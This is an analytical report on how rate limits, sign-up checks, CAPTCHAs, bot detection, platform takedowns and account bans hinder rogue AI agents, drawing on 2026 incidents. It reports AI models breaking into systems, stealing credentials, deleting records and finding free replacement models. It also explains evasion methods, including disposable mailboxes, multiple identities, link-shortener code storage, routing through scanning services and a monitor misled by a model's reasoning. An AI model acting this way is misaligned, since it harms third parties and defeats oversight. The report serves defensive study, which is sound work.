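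People who install packages can add a delay of their own. In the 12 attacks Santos-Grueiro studied, the malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious versions, whether the intruder had used a stolen token or a hijacked account. The rule also delays urgent security fixes by a day, and it works only if somebody else finds the malicious code first.

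## How much do rate limits, sign-up checks and bot detection slow an agent?

An agent that finds no working credential has to open its own accounts, and any agent has to send requests. Rate limits greatly slow attacks that need many attempts on one target, such as guessing a password, but they do little against an agent that needs only a few requests or can easily get more accounts. Sign-up checks determine how easily it can get those accounts. In one 2026 incident, an Anthropic model could not raise the money for a phone number, but then found a free email service that made one unnecessary.

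### The token bucket

Many services enforce a rate limit with a token bucket. These tokens are only counters, unrelated to the access tokens that agents steal. Each customer has a bucket that holds up to b tokens and refills at r tokens a minute. Every request uses one token, and when the bucket is empty the service refuses requests until more tokens arrive. In T minutes a customer can spend at most the b tokens in a full bucket plus the rT that arrive:

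requests from one identity ≤ b + rT

requests from k identities ≤ k(b + rT)

An identity here is whatever the service counts, such as an account, a key or a network address. Suppose the storage company sets b at 500 and r at 100, and an agent wants to copy a million photographs that any customer may download. The table shows how many accounts the agent needs to meet each deadline, and what those accounts cost at two invented prices.

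| Deadline | Requests per account | Accounts needed | Cost at 10 cents each | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,008,500 | 1 | $0.10 | $20 |
| One day | 144,500 | 7 | $0.70 | $140 |
| One hour | 6,500 | 154 | $15.40 | $3,080 |

How much a rate limit slows an agent depends on what another account costs. The limit hardly matters if an account costs 10 cents, but at $20 an agent without money would have to wait a week.

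New accounts also start with full buckets, so an agent with 2,000 new accounts could copy every photograph without waiting for a refill. A service can prevent this by giving new customers a small bucket and enlarging it as they establish a history of normal use.

Network addresses are a particularly weak way to identify an agent, because it can change them without signing up again with the target. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes a group of agents, apparently from inside OpenAI, that shared answers to web research tasks on public wikis. The agents used addresses belonging to two cloud companies and to Tor, a network that hides where its users are.

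If a service limits total use across all users, an agent can't get around the limit by using multiple identities. The agents that collusion.wiki describes wrote about 18,000 posts, most of them on an old German wiki that had received 20 edits in the past decade. If the wiki had accepted only 100 edits a day in total, that many posts would have taken six months. However, anyone can use up a shared allowance and lock out everyone else, which would be intolerable on a busy wiki but would hardly matter on a disused one.

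### What the July request rate shows

The 17,613 actions that Hugging Face recovered from the July intrusion span nearly 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. The average was one every 11 seconds on July 11, the busiest day, and one every 18 seconds from that day onwards, when the agents were breaking into Hugging Face's own systems.

These rates are low. The storage company's limit of 100 requests a minute is more than 36 times the overall average, and a person can trigger dozens of requests by opening a single web page. A volume limit loose enough for honest customers would not have stopped agents working at this pace.

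However, one action can involve many requests. One logged command can start a script that contacts every machine on a network, and noze reports that the agents reached 181 devices on Hugging Face's private network. The program they left on compromised workers checked for new commands every five seconds. In a full day on one worker, it would make 17,280 requests, nearly the number of actions recovered from the entire intrusion.

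The agents also sent far more traffic than average to some outside services. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* found that they created almost a million links on a link shortener, which turns long web addresses into short ones. At first the agents could load web pages but not submit anything to them, so they stored programs in fragments across chains of links. The investigators reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code, or about one for every dozen links.

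A million links over the same 108 hours averages about two and a half a second. If the shortener had limited each identity to 100 new links an hour, the agents would have needed more than 90 identities to create that many in that time. An ordinary rate limit could therefore have hindered them, though they might have found those identities or moved to another service.

Other groups of OpenAI agents also left public traces, which vary just as widely in volume. Fortune (2026) reports several of them.

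| Where | What the agents did | Could a cap have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher's chemistry wiki | Close to 30 edits between May and July | No, a keen volunteer might make as many |
| Text-sharing sites | More than 100 messages | Probably not |
| Public wikis, mainly one in German | About 18,000 posts | Yes, if it covered the whole wiki |
| Vanderbilt University's website | Tens of thousands of visits to one news page | Probably, if it covered the page |
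| A link shortener | Almost a million links | Yes, unless identities were cheap |

The agents in the first two rows were passing links and messages to each other, which takes very little traffic. Agents that only need to exchange a password or a plan can stay below almost any rate limit. Limits are more useful against agents that must build a tool out of someone else's service, because an improvised tool often needs far more requests than a normal one.

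### Guessing and scanning

Rate limits work best against guessing. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values, so an intruder needs about 500,000 guesses on average. At 100 guesses a second, that takes less than an hour and a half. If the service allows only five wrong guesses an hour on each account, the same number of guesses takes about 11 years. Using more identities does not help the intruder, because the service counts wrong guesses against the account under attack. However, this also lets a stranger lock the owner out by deliberately guessing wrong.

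A limit on guesses does not stop an intruder who guesses the password in the first few tries or already has it, as OpenAI's agents did with the login from the Pastebin archive. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into real companies during tests. Their methods included exploiting weak passwords and using parts of websites that required no login.

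One of those models, an internal research version, scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found a company it could break into. Anthropic later said each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so the model must have averaged at least four targets a minute. A rate limit on any one website would have affected little of the scan, since each target received only a small share of the requests. All of the requests passed through the network the scan came from, where a cap on how many new addresses a machine may contact in an hour would have slowed the scan severely. Only the company running that machine or its network could impose such a cap.

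A website's own rate limit works against an agent that searches the site for forgotten files or unprotected pages, especially if the limit counts failed requests. Honest customers rarely request thousands of pages that don't exist, so a limit on failed requests could be much tighter than a limit on all requests without troubling many of them. Most of the actions recovered from the July intrusion failed, but such a limit would have been less effective where the agents spread their failures across several services.

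### The price of another identity

Services use several checks to make a second account harder to get than the first.

| Check | What the applicant needs | Cost of a further identity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | A mailbox that can receive a message | Often nothing | Free and disposable mailboxes |
| Phone | A number that can receive a code | Usually the price of a number | Numbers for rent |
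| Payment card | A card that the bank approves | Another card, if the service limits accounts per card | Stolen or borrowed cards |
| CAPTCHA | The answer to a puzzle meant for humans | A little time | Software or hired people that can solve it |
| Proof of work | The result of a long calculation | Computer time | Other people's computers |
| Government ID | A document, often with a live picture of a face | Another person | Forgeries and willing helpers |

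Anthropic accidentally tested some of these checks in its PyPI incident. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a computer and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the Python package registry, which required an account.

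The PyPI account required an email address, and the email provider required a phone number. The model looked for a free number and found none. It then tried to pay for one, using credentials for online payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency, but failed. It then found a disposable email provider that required no phone number and that PyPI had not blocked. It used that address to register and published three versions of the package.

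The phone number was the most effective obstacle, because it cost money and the model had none. But an agent only has to pay for the cheapest identity a service accepts. PyPI did not ask for a phone number itself, so the model needed only one unblocked email provider that did not ask for one either. Blocking that provider would help only until an agent found another. A service that wants the protection of a phone check has to run the check itself and will lose some customers by doing so.

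The incident also gives a rough upper bound on the delay, because the whole run, including everything the model did before and after signing up, took no more than about 34 hours of active work. The model worked alone, and a group of agents would have to find a suitable provider only once.

Leaked accounts also limit how much an agent would have to pay for access. Marshall's scan of GitLab cost about four cents per live credential, although most would be for services an agent does not need. If a service's keys are easy to find in public, a stricter sign-up form mainly encourages an agent to look for a leaked key. Fortune reports that almost anyone could get the API keys some of these agents used for FBI crime data, and that some people with keys guarded them poorly. The agents' visits to Vanderbilt's news page left one user's key in a publicly readable log.

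Proof of work requires a computer to complete a calculation that takes some time but that the service can check almost instantly. It does not try to tell humans from machines. If every sign-up took 10 seconds of computing, the 154 accounts in the earlier example would take an agent 26 minutes on one processor, or a few minutes on several. The same puzzle would hinder someone who wanted millions of accounts. A harder puzzle would delay the agent more, but it would also take much longer on an old phone, so honest users with poor equipment would wait longest. If the agent used a hijacked computer, it would not pay for the electricity.

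A government ID check is the hardest of these to pass repeatedly, because each person has only a few documents. An escaped agent has none, so it would have to forge one, steal one or persuade somebody to help, and each of those risks discovery. The check is much weaker against misuse by people, but it does give investigators a name.

### CAPTCHAs and bot detection

A CAPTCHA is a task that is easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photographs that show a bus. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, cites the 1,022-page transcript that Anthropic released and reports that a CAPTCHA stumped Mythos 5 when the model tried to register at PyPI. The model eventually registered, so the CAPTCHA only delayed it.

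According to Swarm traces, the July agents tried to build programs that would solve CAPTCHAs, which suggests that the puzzles were an obstacle. But if one agent out of several hundred builds a working solver and shares it, the whole group can use it for every new account without repeating the work.

These incidents show that CAPTCHAs still caused capable models trouble in mid-2026, but they do not show how often models pass them. The long-term trend favours the models, because designers cannot keep making puzzles harder as models improve. The puzzles have to stay easy enough for nearly everyone, including people who are tired, old or using a small screen.

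For this reason, many websites rely more on bot detection than on puzzles. Bot detection looks for signs of automation. It may check whether the visitor's IP address belongs to a home or a data centre, whether the browser behaves like an ordinary one, and how the visitor moves the mouse or fills in a form. The site gives suspicious visitors a puzzle or blocks them, and other visitors may not see any check.

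OpenAI's agents avoided many of these controls by using other companies' browsers. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a report by the security firm Asymmetric Security, describes how agents used urlquery, a service that opens suspicious links in a browser and publishes what it finds. The agents had it load pages containing their own code, then read the results in its public reports. The July agents used a screenshot service in a similar way. In both cases the target website received a visit from a real browser run by a legitimate company, and nothing about that browser identified the agent behind it.

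The target could block the scanning service, but that would also stop people from using it to check whether the site was safe. The service is better placed to act because it can see the code that a customer submits and limit how many pages each customer opens.

### The disposable mailboxes

In October 2026, news reports added that OpenAI's agents had used temporary email accounts. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, wrote that the agents had created "burner" inboxes through urlquery and opened accounts on browser and scanning services. The article also covers the breach of Australia's Medicare system and the Hugging Face intrusion, which Smalley dates to June instead of July, so readers could easily link the inboxes to the wrong incident.

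The claim comes from the investigation by Majid and colleagues, also published on October 1. It concerns agents that were researching public statistics between March and September, including Australian prescription data, United Nations trade figures and American university data. One message it reproduces comes from the German wiki, where on June 21 an agent asked others for the same Australian data. On September 4, collusion.wiki had reported that the agents there seemed to have obtained disposable addresses, and judged that these agents were probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The mailboxes therefore belong to the web research incidents, and are also unrelated to the disposable address that Anthropic's model used at PyPI.

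Majid and colleagues describe the sign-ups as attempts to create accounts, which is more cautious than the news report's description. They note that a temporary mailbox could receive the messages services send to confirm a registration. Their investigation took 48 hours and used only public data. Smalley noted that no outside experts had confirmed the findings. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating and that much of the activity involved routine research tasks.

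Models from two companies, working on unrelated tasks, thus turned to the same kind of service. An email check slows an agent very little unless the website also refuses disposable addresses, and even then the check relies on a list that someone has to keep up to date.

### Who else gets stopped

Each of these checks also stops honest people. A picture puzzle excludes blind users unless there is an alternative, and an audio version doesn't help someone who is also deaf. A phone check excludes people who have no number or share one with their family. People without a bank account can't supply a card, and many refugees and homeless people lack the documents for an identity check.

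Stricter checks also reduce privacy. Many people use disposable email addresses to avoid advertising, and some use Tor because their government watches them. A website that blocks both shuts out these people as well as some agents. A company that collects passport scans has to store them or pay someone else to, and a thief who steals one can use it to pass another company's check. Demanding a passport makes little sense for an account that can only post comments on a wiki, but it is much easier to justify for one that can rent a thousand servers.

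Bot detection can now also block AI agents that people use legitimately. Somebody who cannot use a mouse may ask an agent to fill in a form or book a train. The website may not be able to tell that agent from one collecting accounts for an attack. Blocking all automated visitors stops both, but it harms the person with a disability more because the attacker can try another website.

### Agents that sign their requests

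Web Bot Auth is a way for honest agents to identify themselves. The company that operates an agent creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its website. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The site fetches the published key to check the signature. A stranger can't produce a valid signature without the private key, and a copied signature soon expires.

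Signatures are a much better way to identify agents than the names programs give themselves, which anyone can copy. A website could let signed agents skip the CAPTCHA, give each operator its own rate limit, and complain to a named company if one of its agents misbehaved. Because the limit would apply to the operator, an agent could not get a fresh allowance by opening a new account.

But a signature only shows who sent a request, not whether the agent is doing what its operator wants, and a rogue agent can leave the signature off. Websites can't refuse all unsigned requests as long as ordinary people's browsers send them. They can only treat unsigned visitors with more suspicion, which means using the puzzles and identity checks that signing was supposed to spare people. An agent might also steal a signing key or send its requests through a reputable service.

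Signing would be more useful if AI developers signed every request that left their data centres, whether or not the agent cooperated. A website that received strange requests would then know which company to call. This would have helped the owner of the German wiki only where the agents connected directly from OpenAI's systems. It would not have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker in July, because those agents worked from a hijacked workspace at Modal, where OpenAI could not have signed their requests.

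## How well do platforms notice and remove a misbehaving agent?

An agent that has passed the sign-up checks, or avoided them with a stolen key, can still lose its access if the platform notices what it is doing. Platforms are fairly good at removing harmful material, such as a malicious package or a spam message, often within hours, but they are much worse at recognising that an AI agent is behind it. In most of the incidents AI developers disclosed in 2026, the developer found the agent weeks or months later by searching its own records, and then told the victim.

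### From a signal to a suspension

Abuse detection starts with signals, which are facts about an account that are more common among offenders than among honest customers. The storage company from the earlier example might look at four kinds:

- **Account:** the customer used a disposable email address, or the same browser has opened 30 accounts.
- **Payment:** the card has already paid for accounts that the company suspended.
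- **Content:** a scanner recognises a known attack program among the photographs.
- **Behaviour:** the customer downloads files at a steady pace all day and all night.

None of these signals proves much alone, because honest people also use disposable addresses and run overnight backups. The company therefore combines them into a score, giving more weight to signals that better separate past offenders from everyone else. It might respond to a middling score with a puzzle or a lower rate limit. It sends accounts with high scores to a human reviewer and automatically suspends those with the highest, with a right of appeal.

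Rogue agents are hard to catch this way because they are rare. Suppose a million new accounts include ten that belong to rogue agents. A detector flags nine of the ten, along with one in every thousand honest accounts. It raises about 1,009 alarms, and nine of them are right. In general:

share of alarms that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of accounts that belong to rogue agents, r is the share of those that the detector flags, and f is the share of honest accounts that it flags. In this example, only 0.9% of the alarms are right, and reviewing them all would take 84 hours at five minutes each. If the same detector were looking for spammers, and one new account in ten belonged to a spammer, 99% of its alarms would be right. Platforms can therefore act quickly against spam and fraud. They will treat an agent that behaves like a spammer the same way, but probably not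 one that behaves like a busy customer.

Some signs point to an agent in particular. Elastic, a security software company, lists several that Hugging Face's staff noticed in July. The intruders repeated commands that had already worked, followed skilled attacks with malformed ones, and left the names of AI benchmarks in their searches. Elastic recommends using these signs to help interpret other alerts, not as grounds for blocking anyone. That seems right, since a better model will make fewer such slips. Elastic's main advice is to watch for results that matter whoever causes them, such as a program collecting passwords it has no reason to read.

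### What each platform can see

| Platform | What it can see | What it usually can't see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code host | Files, their history and the accounts that changed them | What the code does on other people's machines | Remove the files, suspend the account, revoke its tokens |
| Package registry | Each package, its uploader and the number of downloads | What happens after someone installs it | Quarantine the package so that nobody can install it |
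| Cloud provider | Payments, machines rented, where their traffic goes and how much | The contents of encrypted traffic | Switch off the machine |
| Website | Pages requested, forms submitted, failed logins | What the visitor does anywhere else | Discard a form, block an address, close an account |
| AI model provider | The customer's instructions and the model's answers | Most of what happens outside the conversation | Refuse a request, close the account |

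An AI provider is best placed to tell what an agent is trying to do, because it can read the agent's plan as well as its actions. Other platforms have to infer the agent's purpose from the few actions they can see. A package registry might see only one upload from a new account, a cloud provider an ordinary rented server, and a website a few hundred page requests.

An agent can make those fragments look even more ordinary by sending its traffic through reputable public services. Suppose a hijacked machine collects its commands from a text-sharing site. Neither the company that owns the machine nor the site's operator has much reason to raise an alarm. The company sees an encrypted connection to a site its own programmers visit every day, but can't see which page the machine read, and blocking the site would annoy the programmers. The site's operator can read the page, but sees only a block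 of scrambled characters, much like the files and error logs that honest users post.

OpenAI's agents used this method in July, but an agent can use it without attacking anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link shorteners to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

The owner of a machine is more likely to notice a misbehaving agent if they check which program is connecting as well as where it connects. A programmer's browser may visit a text-sharing site for many reasons, but a server that only converts datasets has almost no reason to. Elastic therefore suggests an alert when a particular kind of program first contacts an unfamiliar address. This works well on a server with a narrow job but badly on a programmer's laptop, which routinely contacts unfamiliar addresses.

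### Who noticed the agents of 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion was unusual because the victim noticed it first. Eight other cases went differently.

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. It found the first three in a review that it began on July 23, after OpenAI's announcement, and the fourth in August, in a set of transcripts that the first review had missed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the police's account of the Philadelphia case. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* has the fullest description of the case involving Meta's model, and Willison quotes a news report on Google's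 model.

| Agent and date | What it did | Defence it met | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Not described | Anthropic, in August, about seven months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April or later | Attacked a real company in four runs, took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Not enough to stop it in any of the four runs | Anthropic, on July 24, up to three months later |
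| Claude Mythos 5, before July 24 | Published a malicious package on PyPI and used credentials it stole | Sign-up checks, then removal of the package | PyPI's systems removed the package in about an hour; Anthropic found the agent on July 24 |
| Internal Anthropic research model, before July 24 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Weak: an exposed page gave away credentials | Anthropic, on July 24; the model had stopped by itself |
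| OpenAI research agent, June 19 | Ran commands on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | None that held; a software flaw made a password unnecessary | OpenAI, by August 12, within 54 days; it told the agency after 83 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, July 18 | Sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website | Spam filter, which held | Anthropic, which told the police on October 7, after 81 days |
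| Meta's Muse Spark, disclosed August 5 | Exploited a flaw in another company's systems | Not described | Meta confirmed it; no date given for the intrusion |
| Google's Gemini, May | Broke into three companies, in one case by guessing | A password too weak to hold in one case | Google confirmed it in September, about four months later |

Automatic defences worked in two of these cases. PyPI removed the package, and the Philadelphia website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Neither defence depended on identifying an AI as responsible, which is why both could act quickly. But for the same reason, neither led anyone to Anthropic. The police found the tip in their website's records only after Anthropic had told them to look. PyPI had an account registered with a disposable email address, so it had no obvious person to contact.

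Victims were bad at detecting agents that got into their private systems. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had detected anything. Two is a small sample, but the intrusions were not subtle, and one of the three victims was a security company. Anthropic also found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents.

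In Australia, the agent had been researching medical spending and first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it moved on to the Medicare portal, which a different agency runs. It used the portal's public reporting page to run commands on the server, read parts of some internal files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information. The test file would have been a good signal for anyone monitoring the server, because displaying statistics doesn't require creating one.

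The delays in the table also measure different things. PyPI's hour is how long an object stayed available, while Philadelphia's 81 days are how long it took for a person at the affected organisation to understand what had happened. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, though Fortune's dates are nearly 12 weeks apart. The tip did no known harm because the spam filter had already stopped it. A similar delay over a stolen password would let an intruder use it throughout.

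### How fast do registries remove malicious packages?

Package registries have the best records of how quickly a platform responds. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives response times for two attacks in March 2026. One was on LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting programs to AI models, and the other was on telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services. In both cases, attackers used credentials exposed by the attack on the Trivy scanner to publish malicious versions of the package. There is no sign that an AI agent was involved, but PyPI would use the same defences against one.

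| Package on PyPI | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 hour 19 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Mythos 5's package | Not given | Not given | About 1 hour |

The closest figure for npm is the median of 3.1 hours that Santos-Grueiro found across 12 attacks, so a few hours is a reasonable expectation for a package that people already trust. That is quick compared with the incidents above but slow compared with the attacks, since the worm that hit TanStack in May needed only six minutes.

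PyPI relies heavily on outsiders to notice malware. It gets about 700 to 800 new projects every day, too many for its small staff to examine by hand. Any user can report a project by clicking a button, and 13 people reported LiteLLM. One of them, Callum McMahon, used Claude to confirm that the code was malicious and find out where to report it (Willison, 2026, *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*). Reports from trusted security researchers carry extra weight, and enough of them trigger an automatic quarantine.

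After the first report, automatic quarantine took 45 minutes longer to remove telnyx than PyPI's staff took to remove LiteLLM. Automatic quarantine can act without an administrator, but it still needs reports from enough trusted people. LiteLLM's popularity probably helped too, because more users could notice something wrong.

LiteLLM's popularity also increased the harm from each minute of delay. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or nearly 800 times a minute. Had PyPI removed them after an hour, as it did with Mythos 5's package, the total would have been about 47,000 at the same rate. Not every download means a new victim, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Still, the number of downloads possible within an hour shows why PyPI also recommends that users wait three days before installing a new version.

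Mythos 5's package had an unfamiliar name and no existing users, which makes it more typical of the malware that registries catch. Fifteen systems installed it in the hour it was available. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that install new packages to examine them. PyPI may have responded quickly because of reports from such firms, though neither Anthropic nor PyPI has confirmed this.

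The hour was still long enough for one firm's scanner to leak its credentials, which the model used to get into the firm's live database. Removing the package could not undo that theft, and it did not stop the agent, which was preparing another malicious package when its session ran out of time. A registry can remove a package and close an account, but somebody else has to revoke the stolen credentials and find the machine the agent is running on.

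When an intruder takes over a real maintainer's account, the platform also has to revoke any credentials the intruder created there. After a phishing attack in July 2025, PyPI (2025) removed two malicious releases of the num2words package and revoked two API tokens that the intruders had created. If PyPI had only deleted the releases, the intruders could have used the tokens to publish more.

### When an AI company closes the account

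A person who misuses a commercial model has to send their instructions to the company that runs it. This gives the company a chance to catch an attack that each victim sees only in part.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. In September 2025 the company detected what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group had presented its work as defensive security testing and divided it into tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic spent about ten days tracing the operation, banned the accounts as it identified them, and notified the organisations affected. The group had already broken into a few of them, but Anthropic's bans took away its access to Claude.

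Gambit Security described another case, in which an intruder used Claude in a breach of Mexican government bodies. Anthropic banned the accounts involved too. In both cases the ban came after the first intrusion, so it limited only further damage.

A banned customer can try again with a new identity or go to another provider. An open-weight model running on the user's own computer is harder to stop, because the developer never receives the instructions and has no account to close. A commercial host that rents out access to the same model can read the requests and ban the customer, but a careful offender with suitable hardware can avoid using a host. Only the other platforms in the outer layer, such as the websites under attack, can then see the offender's activity.

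The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 could have used Chinese open-weight models. It risked exposure by using Claude instead, perhaps because Claude was better at the work. That reason weakens as open models catch up, so bans by AI companies are likely to affect a shrinking share of the most capable offenders.

AI companies can also miss misbehaviour by their own models. The Claude models in the four incidents ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its public products. Anthropic later checked its monitoring against three of the incidents and found that the filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three. But a newer monitor, which analyses a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the attack as causing no real harm.

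PyPI could not be misled by that reasoning because it had no access to it. Its systems removed the package using only the package itself and any reports about it. An AI company's monitor has much more information than a registry, but some of it comes from the agent. This is good evidence that the outer layer can fail for different reasons from the defences inside AI companies, as defence in depth requires.

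### Are the disclosed cases typical?

The table includes only incidents that somebody found and that a company then published or confirmed to a journalist. Most came from tests or research tasks whose full transcripts the developer had kept. An agent running on stolen weights, or on an open-weight model in somebody's home, leaves no such transcript, and if it never set off an alarm, nobody would know to count it. The table could therefore make detection look much better than it is.

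The sample also leaves out many successes. When a spam filter stops an agent's message or a cloud company closes an agent's account for fraud, the incident is normally recorded as ordinary spam or fraud. The Philadelphia tip would have sat uncounted in a spam folder if Anthropic had not looked for it. So the cases could also make platforms look worse than they are, and nobody has the data to tell which error is larger.

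Anthropic's second search partly addresses this objection. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Because Anthropic searched its own records instead of starting from victims' complaints, the result is a fairer measure of how often victims notice. This evidence suggests that they rarely do, at least when the intruder is a single agent and the damage is limited.

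The search also has weaknesses. It relied on a Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by Claude models, and an earlier version had missed a whole set of transcripts. It did not cover other developers' models. Anthropic's October report added milder cases, including ones in which Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server or got around a token or fee that protected data. Some involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them had noticed.

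Other disclosures contain even less. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls Meta's first statement "very brief and vague", though Fortune (2026) reports that the company promised a full retrospective. Public databases depend on what companies release. The AI Incident Database (2026) dates the Mythos 5 case to July 30, the day Anthropic announced it, as a fallback. Using such dates to measure how long incidents go unnoticed would give a delay of zero.

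METR has proposed a better method. It wants AI companies to log every incident systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 cases at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Such logs would help measure the outer defence if they also recorded whether an outside platform had noticed, blocked or reported the agent, though they could not cover agents that no developer is running.

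### Each platform has one piece

A second objection is that good detection achieves little if platforms don't share their findings. In January, an early Claude model broke into other organisations' systems during a test built by Irregular, which evaluates models for several AI developers. Irregular also ran the tests behind Anthropic's other three incidents and the Google and Meta cases. If a victim had noticed the January intrusion and traced it to Irregular, Irregular might have checked its other tests before Gemini broke into three more companies in May.

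Sharing also makes weak signals much more useful. In the earlier example, a detector raised 1,009 alarms about new accounts, and nine were right. Suppose another platform supplies a list of network addresses that someone has used to test stolen keys, and that 90% of the rogue agents' accounts use an address on the list, compared with 0.9% of the honest accounts. Checking the alarms against the list leaves about 17 accounts, of which eight belong to rogue agents. A reviewer could examine all 17 in an hour and a half.

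Sharing signals between platforms helps only if the second platform's signal adds something new. If both platforms treat everyone at a university as suspicious because its students share a few network addresses, combining their lists repeats the mistake. If one platform wrongly suspends a customer, sharing could lock that person out of several services, with no single company responsible for hearing the appeal. Privacy law also limits what companies may tell one another about their customers, and competitors have commercial reasons to share little.

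Those concerns are strongest for information about people, but much of what platforms need to share is about things such as files and keys. A registry can publish the digital fingerprint of a malicious file without naming anyone. GitHub already sends exposed keys to the companies that issued them, and PyPI's trusted reporters share their findings on malware. These narrow arrangements work because the recipient can check the claim and knows what to do about it. If a warning says that an account "may be an AI agent", the recipient can't check it and doesn't know how to respond.

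AI companies could share more of this kind of evidence. Anthropic notified the organisations it knew were affected by the 2025 espionage campaign, but its public report contained no network addresses or code samples that other companies could look for in their own records. Offenders would learn from such details which of their methods are known, but they would learn much of that from the bans anyway. Publishing the details a few weeks late would therefore be easier to justify than leaving them out.

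Warnings can also go unread for hours. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for the Medicare portal at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, Australian time, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message nearly 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its handling of the case and offered to help develop ways for AI developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

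OpenAI's delay was much longer than the agency's. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12 but took another four weeks to send the email. A staffed emergency contact at each agency would have saved a few days, and a deadline for developers to notify victims could have saved most of a month. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when the agency did not know it had been attacked and OpenAI may not have known its agent was responsible.

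## Can friction stop an agent from sustaining and copying itself?

Outside defences can stop a population of AI agents from growing, even if no single defence reliably stops an agent, as long as together they remove copies faster than the copies replace themselves. In the tests of 2025 and 2026, identity checks and the difficulty of earning money were still serious obstacles, but they matter much less to an agent that runs a free model on hijacked machines. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, classed full escape as still hypothetical in October, although agents had already broken out of test environments and into other people's systems.

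### What a long-lived agent has to keep supplied

To run, an agent needs either a copy of a model's weights or access to a hosted model. The weights of the best closed models are hard to take. Anthropic and OpenAI require a second person to approve access to the weights, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). No outside control stops an agent from downloading an open-weight model instead.

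An agent that doesn't have its model's weights can use a hosted model through somebody else's API key, a theft that security firms call LLMjacking. The key's owner pays until they notice the bill, the account reaches its spending cap, or somebody revokes the key. These limits matter more as the agent multiplies, because copies that share a key also share its cap, and all of them stop when the key stops working. If each key had the $100 monthly cap that Ayrey assumed, a thousand copies each spending $100 a month would need a thousand keys. Ayrey's scan of Hugging Face found fewer than 800 for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Some keys have far higher caps, and an agent could look for keys elsewhere, but stolen keys still suit an agent running a few copies better than one running many.

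Some agents have looked for a replacement model without being told to. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to use an account for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The account had run out of credit, so Opus searched online for a free model and used it instead.

Customer checks apply most directly to computing power. A cloud company can ask who is renting a server, refuse untraceable payments, and look harder at large orders. An agent could get around these checks by using a shell company or a human helper, buying gaming cards from shops, or finding a provider that doesn't check its customers. Some providers have rented out servers with eight high-end AI chips without any identity check. Customer checks are therefore better at limiting the number of copies than at preventing any from running. One rented server looks like any other, but renting a thousand requires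 either one conspicuous account or many identities. An agent on hijacked machines avoids the checks, and its survival depends on whether the owners notice.

An agent that rents servers also needs an income. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze suspicious payments, and agents have had trouble earning money. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.7, given $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, earned nothing in any of four runs. That is a small test, and an agent prepared to commit fraud might do better.

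Finally, the agent has to recover when it loses a machine, an account or a key. It needs backups in several places and a way to notice that a copy has stopped responding. The outside control here is the takedown, in which a host switches off a server, an internet provider disconnects an infected customer, or a platform closes the account that passes messages between copies.

### METR's case that nothing decisive stands in the way

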